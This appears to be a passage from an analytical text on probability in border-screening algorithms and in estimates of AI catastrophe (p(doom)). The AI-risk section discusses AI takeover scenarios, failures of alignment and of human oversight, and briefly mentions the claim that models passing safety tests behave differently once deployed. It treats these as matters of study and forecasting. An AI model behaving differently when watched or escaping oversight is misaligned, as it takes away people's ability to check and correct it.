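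To find the factors, the program calculates a penalty for each past booking, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is 2.3 if it gave a smuggler a 10% chance of being one, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. It then adjusts the factors slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats this many times. Developers test the result on bookings they held back, because a program can fit coincidences in its training cases and fail on new ones.

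Deep learning removes another human choice. In logistic regression, developers usually decide which details the program considers. A deep neural network forms its own combinations of details, called features, by passing the data through many layers of calculation. Amoore (2022), in *Machine learning political orders*, quotes leading computer scientists on how this works with photographs. The first layer detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers assemble these into parts of familiar objects. A network trained on bookings might similarly combine the fare, the seat and the hour of purchase in a way that no customs officer had considered and that perhaps none could put into words.

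### Which steps are statistical and which are policy

A score does nothing until officials choose a threshold above which the software raises a flag. Take the same population as in the e-Borders example, with 100 smugglers among 1,000,000 bookings, and suppose a classifier has scored them all. The officials' choice might have these results:

| Flag bookings that score at least | Bookings flagged | Smugglers among them | Share of flags that are correct | Smugglers missed |
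|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20,000 | 60 | 0.3% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% | 76 |
| 2% | 300 | 12 | 4% | 88 |

The program and the scores are identical in every row. Officials who weigh expected loss can calculate the threshold as the break-even probability. With the losses assumed in the e-Borders example, questioning a passenger is worthwhile above a score of 0.05%, and detaining one is worthwhile above 2%. A manager might instead set the threshold to produce as many flags as the staff can handle. A minister who insisted on missing nobody would have to lower the threshold until the program flagged even the most ordinary-looking smuggler, which would mean stopping nearly everyone. That minister would be reasoning possibilistically, even though the scores are probabilities.

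Officials also choose what the program should predict before any calculation starts. Because there are hardly any past attackers to learn from, developers of a counter-terrorism program may train it on something more common, such as past refusals of entry. The program would then learn to predict, perhaps accurately, whom officials refuse rather than who is likely to attack.

The records also depend on where officers searched. Suppose two routes each carry 100,000 passengers, including 100 smugglers. If officers search 10% of passengers on the first route and 1% on the second, they will catch about 10 smugglers on the first and 1 on the second. If developers treat everyone officers did not catch as innocent, the program will rate the first route as ten times as dangerous. If they train it only on the passengers officers searched, it will find the same rate on both routes, 1 smuggler per 1,000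 searches. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

### Amara Majeed and the deep border

On 25 April 2019, four days after the Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka, Sri Lankan authorities published photographs of suspects. One showed Amara Majeed, a Muslim American whose parents had emigrated from Sri Lanka. The police issued a correction later that day, but Majeed had already received racist abuse and death threats. According to Amoore, a facial recognition program had given her photograph a similarity score above the state's threshold for identifying a suspect.

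A similarity score measures how alike two faces are by the program's criteria, but people can easily mistake it for the chance that the faces belong to the same person. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons, police who compare a suspect's face with a million photographs from the internet should expect about 10 false matches. Even if the suspect's own photograph is in the collection and the program finds it, any one match has only a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Those odds are good enough for a detective who wants a list of people to check, but far too low to justify publishing somebody's face. The police could have raised the threshold, or looked for other evidence that Majeed had been in Sri Lanka.

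Amoore thinks that better accuracy would not address what matters about the case. At 18, Majeed had written an open letter to Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, in which she called herself an activist and a feminist and said she had made it her mission to use her life to undo hatred. Amoore argues that a learning system treats a face and a letter alike, and could break both into fragments and find a threat in the combination of "Muslim" and "use my life". But she offers no evidence that the Sri Lankan police analysed the letter, and the known error, a false match that a person chose to publish, did not depend on it. She is therefore describing what such software could do to someone like Majeed.

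Amoore's claim about new suspects is easier to assess. When Tony Blair asked for the e-Borders pilot to cover flights from Pakistan, he named the group he wanted officials to watch. Amoore contrasts this with clustering, in which a program sorts people into groups that nobody has defined in advance. It starts with provisional groups and repeatedly moves people between them to make the members of each group more alike. Anyone near the wrong group comes under suspicion, and the groups may change when new data arrive. Amoore writes that Majeed could say that a description does not resemble her, but could not say "I am not proximate to this cluster".

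A textbook that Amoore quotes says clustering tries to find "natural communities" in data, and she is right to distrust the phrase. Consider three travellers:

- Ana books 2 days ahead and stays for 10 days.
- Ben books 2 days ahead and stays for 40 days.
- Carla books 30 days ahead and stays for 12 days.

If the program measures both details in days, Ana is 30 units from Ben and about 28 from Carla, so it would more readily group her with Carla. If it measures the stay in weeks, Ana is about 4 units from Ben and still 28 from Carla, so it would group her with Ben. A developer who chooses the units, perhaps without much thought, can therefore determine which traveller Ana is grouped with, even though nothing about the travellers has changed.

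Somebody has to label a cluster as dangerous, and can do so by counting. If a cluster of 5,000 travellers includes 5 known smugglers, its rate is 0.1%, ten times the average, and officials can weigh that figure like any other. If nobody has counted, and an official calls the cluster risky because its members remind them of something, the reasoning is possibilistic. Amoore does not distinguish between these two cases when she writes that the non-compliant person is whoever the model decides they may be.

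### Visa applications and the limits of Amoore's evidence

Amoore's best example of a practical consequence is the British Home Office's tool for sorting visa applications into red, amber and green. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, objected that the tool used nationality as a proxy for race. Amoore describes the challenge as successful, although the Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020 before a judge ruled on it. She argues that removing nationality would have solved the problem in a written rule but not in a learned system, which can reconstruct much the same groups from travel patterns or time spent abroad.

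The danger is real, though a written rule about travel patterns could have the same effect. An auditor can test for it by comparing how often a system flags people of different nationalities, and how often those flags are wrong, even if the system never uses nationality. The auditor would need to know people's nationalities, so a government that deletes this data to make screening fairer can make unfair treatment harder to find.

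Some of Amoore's other examples have little to do with machine learning. Bangladesh sent Myanmar the records of 830,000 Rohingya refugees, which the UN refugee agency had helped to collect, and so exposed people to the government they had fled. Paper records could have done the same harm. Amoore also discusses iBorderCtrl, a European trial of software meant to detect emotions at the border. She calls the idea absurd but says such projects have a lasting effect on what people think a border can be, even after officials abandon them. She says that ideas in computer science and ideas about borders "resonate", not that computer science causes governments to change their borders. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against this, since she treats a system's failure and withdrawal as compatible with its continuing influence.

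### Whether learning leaves probability behind

In 2022 Amoore wrote that machine learning breaks in significant ways with traditional statistical and probabilistic ideas of the state and society. Her reason is that a statistician names the variables before measuring how they are related, while a deep network finds its own features. She quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who says that for some problems "there may not be any rules" for a programmer to write. Gökdağ and Karadeniz took the opposite view in August 2026, arguing that such systems intensify probability rather than abandon it.

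For a classifier trained on known outcomes, Gökdağ and Karadeniz have the better case. The training penalty is the logarithm of a probability, so each adjustment is meant to make the program's probabilities fit the record better. A network with a million learned features makes the same kind of calculation as an insurer using a table of ages and postcodes, only with far more details. The calculation is the same whether or not a person named the features in advance.

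Amoore is right that this makes the result harder to question, because an official who cannot say what a feature means cannot easily tell a traveller why it counted. A score between 0 and 1 may also be a poor estimate. Customs could check the scores against the results of later searches, but terrorism cases are too few for such a check.

Anomaly detection, by contrast, needs no past cases of the danger. In *Governing others*, a study of how intelligence agencies use it, Aradau and Blanke (2018) argue that the agencies' data systems now present the dangerous outsider as an anomaly more than as an enemy or someone abnormal. The anomaly may be a dot far from the other dots, a sudden spike in activity, or an unusual point in a network of contacts.

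Bayes's theorem shows what such a system leaves out. The chance that a traveller with a certain booking is dangerous is:

P(danger | booking) = P(booking | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(booking)

An anomaly detector estimates only the last term, which is how rare the booking is. Suppose 1 traveller in 10,000 is a smuggler, and 1 booking in 100,000 has a certain odd pattern. If smugglers show the pattern as rarely as everyone else, the chance that a traveller with such a booking is a smuggler stays at 0.01%. If 1 smuggler in 1,000 shows it, the chance rises to 1%, but the detector would give the booking the same score in both cases.

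A statistician can therefore build an anomaly detector entirely from probabilities and still give officials no idea how likely the danger is. Officials have to supply the link between unusual and dangerous themselves. Anomaly detection is a rough kind of classifier if they have checked that link against past cases, but if they act because something so strange might mean anything, Amoore's account of possibility fits well, as does Aradau and Blanke's view that the anomaly is a new kind of suspect. Whichever technique they use, officials also have to decide where to put the threshold and what should happen to the people above it, and none of these theories settles those questions.

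### The European ruling on passenger records

A European directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data for flights into and out of the EU to a police unit in each member state. The unit compares every passenger with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", partly to find people not previously suspected. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and in 2019 Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that many existing practices no longer complied.

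Citing a European Commission review, the judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected the automated match for at least five out of every six people identified. British operators had rejected a similar share of Semaphore's matches in September 2012, about six in seven. The European figure combines database matches with matches to the criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria worked alone. Reviewers who confirmed a match had decided only that the authorities should look further, so the remaining people were not necessarily criminals.

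The Court then set conditions for the criteria:

- They must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.
- They may draw on how people prepare and make their journeys, where the authorities' experience suggests that this behaviour is linked to such crimes.
- They may not use race, religion, political opinions, health or several other characteristics, and a neutrally worded criterion may not put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.
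- They must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones.
- The police units must review them regularly and use experience to reduce false positives.

A system that followed these conditions would have to take account of the contract sailor who pays cash and the injured skiers whom an e-Borders rule had flagged. The ban on indirect disadvantage also partly answers Amoore's argument that groups learned from data fall outside the law on protected characteristics. In European passenger screening, at least, a government could not defend a system just by saying that race was not an input.

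The Court of Justice of the EU also required a person to review every match. Reviewers must follow clear, objective criteria, and may pass on a name only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The unit must keep records of its processing, including these reviews, whereas Semaphore had kept none of the matches its operators rejected. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion. Amoore had complained that the border guard only carries out a judgement somebody else made earlier. The ruling puts a human decision back between the software and the guard, though a reviewer who rejects five matches in six may start to check them less carefully.

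### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

*A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* describes the directive as allowing both "dynamic" algorithms and pre-established models of behaviour. The judges ruled out the dynamic algorithms, holding that criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them or their weighting without human intervention or review.

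The court also objected that machine-learning systems are opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had matched a particular passenger, which could make human review pointless. The passenger might also be unable to challenge the match in court, especially to argue that it was discriminatory. Under the ruling, officials need not show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must give the passenger enough understanding of how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. A judge who hears the case must be able to examine the criteria.

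It is less clear how much machine learning this rules out. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, reads the passage as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. A system that rewrites its own weights every night is plainly excluded. The four-factor classifier described earlier would probably be allowed if officials trained it once, examined the factors and then fixed them, because it could not change itself and anyone could explain its scores. A deep network frozen after training is the difficult case. It could not change itself either, but nobody could readily explain its matches, so allowing it would fit the wording of the ruling better than the reasons behind it.

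None of these reasons concerns accuracy. The criteria and databases together were wrong about five people in six. A self-learning system might well have made fewer mistakes, but the Court would still have excluded it. Excluding it is defensible, since a traveller who cannot contest a flag gains little from hearing that most flags are correct. But it could also mean that more innocent people have their bookings examined, which the judges did not discuss.

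### What error rate would have sunk the system

The Court asked for evidence about each passenger but demanded much less of the programme as a whole. It accepted that false positives, and the possibility of missing real offenders, limited how suitable the system was. It found the system suitable anyway, because automated processing had already identified passengers who presented a risk. The judges did not say how many such successes there had been, what they had prevented, or what share of wrong matches would have been too high. On this reasoning, it seems that a system wrong about 99 people in 100 might also have passed, provided the reviewers did their work.

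The one-in-six success rate is very high for a search for rare offenders, and a reviewer needs little time to glance at a booking, so an expected-loss calculation might have supported the system too. The Court did weigh the seriousness of the intrusion against the importance of fighting terrorism and serious crime, but the importance of an objective doesn't depend on how likely a measure is to advance it. The Court called the system a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime, so the processing of everyone's data had to be justified, as well as the trouble caused to the people flagged.

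The judges were stricter about flights within the EU. A government may screen all of these only while it faces a terrorist threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The decision to do so must have a time limit and be open to review by a court or an independent body. Without such a threat, the government must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which it has specific indications, and keep checking that the selection is still justified. These rules require officials to change what they do in response to evidence about likelihood. For flights to and from countries outside the EU, the Court allowed governments to screen everybody, reasoning that offenders could evade the system if any group of passengers or any region were left out.

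### Practice after the ruling

National laws changed slowly. In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court applied the ruling and annulled parts of the law that the Ligue had challenged. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, was still urging member states to amend their laws to comply.

The EU has designed a second screening system, for people who can visit without a visa. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require them to apply online for a €20 permit before they travel. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the system indefinitely. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the database that records when non-EU visitors arrive and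 leave. In mid-October there was still no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought the system was unlikely to start before the end of the year.

Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, an algorithm will compare each application with risk indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. A match sends the application to an official, who must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match. The indicators are fixed, and people write and review them, so they resemble e-Borders much more than Amoore's deep border.

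Under the regulation, officials must base some indicators on statistics showing unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal in particular groups. Suppose 2% of all visitors overstay, but 10% of those with a certain combination of age, city and occupation do. That difference would justify checking the group more closely, even though nine in ten of its members leave on time, and officials could drop the indicator if the rate fell. The security indicators can be based on evidence from member states about particular threats, which need not include a rate. The same algorithm can therefore contain both probabilistic and possibilistic rules, which would produce identical matches. The overstaying counts are supposed to come from the Entry/Exit System, so the failures that delayed the permit also affect the evidence for its rules.

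The closest American equivalent is the Automated Targeting System, which US Customs and Border Protection uses to compare travellers with watch lists and intelligence-based rules. In its 2017 report *Border Security*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the agency's checks on people flying to the United States. Through these checks, the agency identified and stopped more than 22,000 travellers it considered high-risk in the 2015 financial year. The auditors found that the agency had not set the performance measures and baselines needed to judge whether the programmes were working. Without them, a rise in the number of people stopped could mean that the rules had improved, that more dangerous people were travelling, or that somebody had lowered a threshold.

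## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are produced

Many AI researchers state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which they call their p(doom). Nobody can check these figures against outcomes, as customs officers can check a screening program's scores against what they later find in passengers' luggage. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began as an inside joke in the late 2000s and became widely known in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI. The figures come mainly from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments, and arguments that divide the catastrophe into steps. All three methods rely on judgement because there are no past cases to count.

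### The event, the deadline and the condition

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites this estimate alongside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at the AI developers Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance at about 50%, without a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

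If the risk were the same every year, Williams's estimate would come to about 33% a year and Hubinger's to a little over 1%. Part of that gap may exist only because they answered different questions. Williams assumed that nobody slows AI down, while Hubinger may have allowed for some chance that somebody does. Deadlines can also change when people repeat an estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from a decade to about four years.

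The word "doom" is just as vague. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from under 0.01%, by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction and others a permanent loss of human power. Someone who expects AI systems to take over the world's governments but leave people alive could honestly give a p(doom) of 1% or 90%, depending on the definition.

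### Surveys of researchers

A survey can put the same question to many people. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several versions of a question about AI catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one version, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers to a version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%.

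The gap between the median and the mean shows how widely the answers varied. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, close to the real figures. The two highest answers would account for almost three quarters of the mean. A journalist could therefore correctly summarize the same answers by reporting that researchers see a one-in-twenty chance or a one-in-six chance.

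Who answers the survey matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event about the danger. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chooses to attend such an event, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI. Self-selection can also skew a survey of researchers if those who worry about extinction are more likely to reply. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor list this non-response bias among the faults of the researcher survey and advise policymakers to ignore aggregate estimates from such surveys.

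The question was still in use in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported putting it word for word to AI models. The models also had to give a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true probability. Their answer of 10% is hardly independent evidence, because the text they were trained on probably includes the surveys and the arguments about them.

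*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in the same month on a newer survey of researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. These preferences can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. One researcher might favour a slowdown because of a 1% risk, while another might accept a 20% risk for the sake of the benefits.

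### Forecasting tournaments

Tournament organizers try to improve on surveys by choosing the forecasters, making them argue with each other and rewarding accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people spent June to October 2022 forecasting dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They included experts in these subjects and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests.

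The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates varied even more within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on a graph. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate, though they were offered money for persuading others.

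The organisers could not reward anyone for being right about extinction in 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that people who work hard on a question should move towards the truth, so a forecaster's best guess about their answers is the truth. Reciprocal scoring has worked for predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it is less likely to work on questions where effort turns up little evidence. Now that the 2022 medians are public, a participant in the next tournament could score well by copying them with small changes.

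By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These were shorter-range questions on subjects that included bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, so an official can't use their records to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which differ by a factor of eight. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would have been only weak evidence, because skill at predicting the growth of solar power may have little to do with skill at judging whether people will lose control of AI.

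The Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, called LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey of this panel from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the loss of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would now be over 800 million people. Panellists gave separate forecasts for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030, remaining a capable assistant, and one where it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chances of an AI catastrophe were:

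| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This wording is much more precise than "doom", though it covers a different event. It includes an engineered plague that kills an eighth of humanity, which the 2023 survey would leave out if civilisation recovered, but excludes a permanent AI takeover that kills no one, which the survey would count. Panellists also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, so they attribute most of the risk in that scenario to AI.

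Even a careful organisation can misdescribe such a number. When the panel began, the Forecasting Research Institute reported 23% as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could be confident that 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario and equally confident that those colleagues would be wrong. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the Institute changed the wording. The change corrected the description of the number but could not show whether rapid progress was likely.

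### Four survival stories

Three philosophers offer a way to build the estimate in the open. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might survive, and give a reason to doubt each:

- In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. Recent progress and the money behind it point the other way.
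- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI more powerful. Such a ban would need the whole world's agreement, although each country and company would gain by carrying on.
- Under alignment, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. Competition for resources, and human attempts to control AI, could create conflict.
- Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any dangerous system. As systems grow more powerful, this has to work almost perfectly, for a very long time.

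Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of failing when its turn comes, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%. The paper works through five imaginary people:

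| Person | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

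Small disagreements about the steps produce large disagreements about the result, as in the estimates of nuclear terrorism that multiply probabilities along a chain of obstacles. If the moderate optimist raises the chance of failure at each step from 50% to 60%, the chance of destruction doubles to 13%. At 40%, it is 2.6%. Hardly anyone could say whether a worldwide ban on AI research has a 40% or a 50% chance of success.

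Outsiders can easily check the paper's arithmetic, and two of its statements need correcting. For someone who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance of success, the paper puts the probability of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower end should be 32% (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316). The paper also says that the strong optimist rates survival as 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does, when in fact the pessimist rates destruction as 6,561 times likelier than the optimist does. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

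Cappelen and colleagues make each safeguard's chance of failure conditional on the earlier failures, so they do not assume that the four safeguards fail independently. Readers who supply their own numbers can easily forget this condition and understate the danger. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a hard problem, where each safeguard fails 90% of the time, or an easy one, where each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying the four figures gives 6%. But once the first safeguard has failed, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises from 50% to 82%. The true chance that all four fail is half of 65.61% plus half of 0.01%, or about 33%, roughly five times the 6% estimate.

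Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success needs at least 75% combined confidence in the other two stories to get below that. They present such confidence as hard to justify, and say their approach puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the danger. But 75% confidence in each of the four stories, which is not obviously unreasonable, gives a p(doom) of 0.4%, about the superforecasters' figure.

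Cappelen and colleagues' 5% also covers a few thousand years. Spread evenly over two thousand years, it would be about 0.26% per century. The risk would presumably be uneven, and they expect it to build up through many dangerous periods, but their figure could be compatible with a much lower one for 2100. The method is most useful for finding where two people disagree. Its users still have to supply four probabilities, each the same sort of judgement that a survey collects.

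### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think no such judgement is good enough for public policy. They do not object to researchers making forecasts or companies using them. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

Induction estimates a probability from past cases. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who are the reference class. Analysts have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build an AI far beyond human ability and whether they will lose control of it.

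Deduction derives a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some forecasters assume that a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain to match it, but even if they are right, nobody can infer from this whether people could control the machine.

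That leaves subjective probability, where forecasters ask others to trust their judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that overestimating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. Their forecasts differ on so few events, and by so little, that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to reliably identify the better forecaster using a common scoring rule.

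That example proves less than they claim, because nobody has to judge a forecaster by a total score. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be under 1%. A critic who looked only at those 500 forecasts would discover the exaggeration. But this does little to defend p(doom), because it would show that the forecaster exaggerates the chances of rare events in general, and the forecaster could still be right about AI.

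Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules can also push estimates up. In their example, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. They concede that there may be reasons for underestimates too, but set them aside because people who want restrictions cite high estimates.

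A reader's comment on their essay points out that a forecast may already account for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to divert it, so a forecast that allowed for their success would be close to zero. An official who took that forecast as a reason not to act would have misunderstood it. Officials need to know the risk both with and without a given measure. The risk without it is easy to define for an asteroid but harder for AI, because companies make AI more controllable in the ordinary course of selling it, and it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean. Williams's 70% forecast is at least explicitly conditional, but it is unclear how much regulation would make it no longer apply.

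### Whether the world can correct the number

The Cosmos Institute's case centres on the second question, about correction. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, anyone could have used the records to show that he was wrong. The Institute asks what could show that somebody's p(doom) of 30% is wrong. If AI goes well, that is consistent with the 70% chance the person gave it, and if it goes badly, there may be nobody left to check the estimate. The Institute concludes that p(doom) describes a state of mind and is about as useful as no number at all.

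This is too strong for forecasts with near deadlines. Suppose someone thinks Williams's 70% and a sceptic's near-zero figure equally likely to be right. If three years pass with no slowdown and no catastrophe, that person should give Williams only a 23% chance of having been right. With the same starting odds, a decade without catastrophe would lower the chance that Hubinger's 10% over a decade was right only from 50% to 47%. Survival can therefore discredit the most alarming short-range forecasts, but it is weak evidence against the moderate ones that people quote more often. Only a catastrophe could discredit the sceptic's forecast as clearly, and by then it would be too late for the correction to be useful.

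Defenders of p(doom) can also point out that numbers make disagreement visible. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If both groups had called the danger "real but uncertain", they might have thought they agreed. After finding a gap of more than 150-fold, they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The Cosmos Institute wants researchers to test claims like these, such as the claim that models that pass safety tests behave differently once in use. It doubts that anyone can derive a probability of extinction from such results, and so far it seems to be right.

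The other reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. As with nuclear terrorism, a government that leaves AI alone is acting as if the danger were too small to justify doing more. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Another reader asked how they could know that if forecasts were so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

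They would answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people. That is a reasonable principle for a liberal state, but it settles only who has to supply the evidence and leaves the size of the danger unknown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far in the other direction. It admits that there is no objective probability, but still calls experts' estimates important inputs to policy because so many knowledgeable people take the danger seriously. Their concern is a good reason to investigate, but it would be just as good a reason without the percentages.

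### Whether forecasters change their minds

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have responded quickly to evidence. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular predictions, revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for code. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

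That confidence lasted less than three months. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

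They said publicly that their model had been wrong, began looking for the reasons, and changed the forecast. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo expected it soonest and gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new evidence also rests partly on judgement. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 3. At the low end, with the same 80% share, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. But anyone can see what the forecast depends on, and later measurements can change it again.

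The November update forecasts capability and gives no probability of catastrophe. The LEAP figures offer a rough way to connect the two. Assuming that progress will be either slow or rapid, the experts' figures for 2100 are a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% then raises the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 8%. Stronger evidence about capability can't push the result above 10%, because that is the experts' estimate of the risk if progress is rapid. METR's measurements at Anthropic don't test that estimate.

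The panel has also begun to repeat questions, which shows whether its members revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat, of a 2025 question about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Members expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. A large effect could be good or bad, so this too is only indirect evidence about catastrophe.

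### Misbehaving agents as evidence

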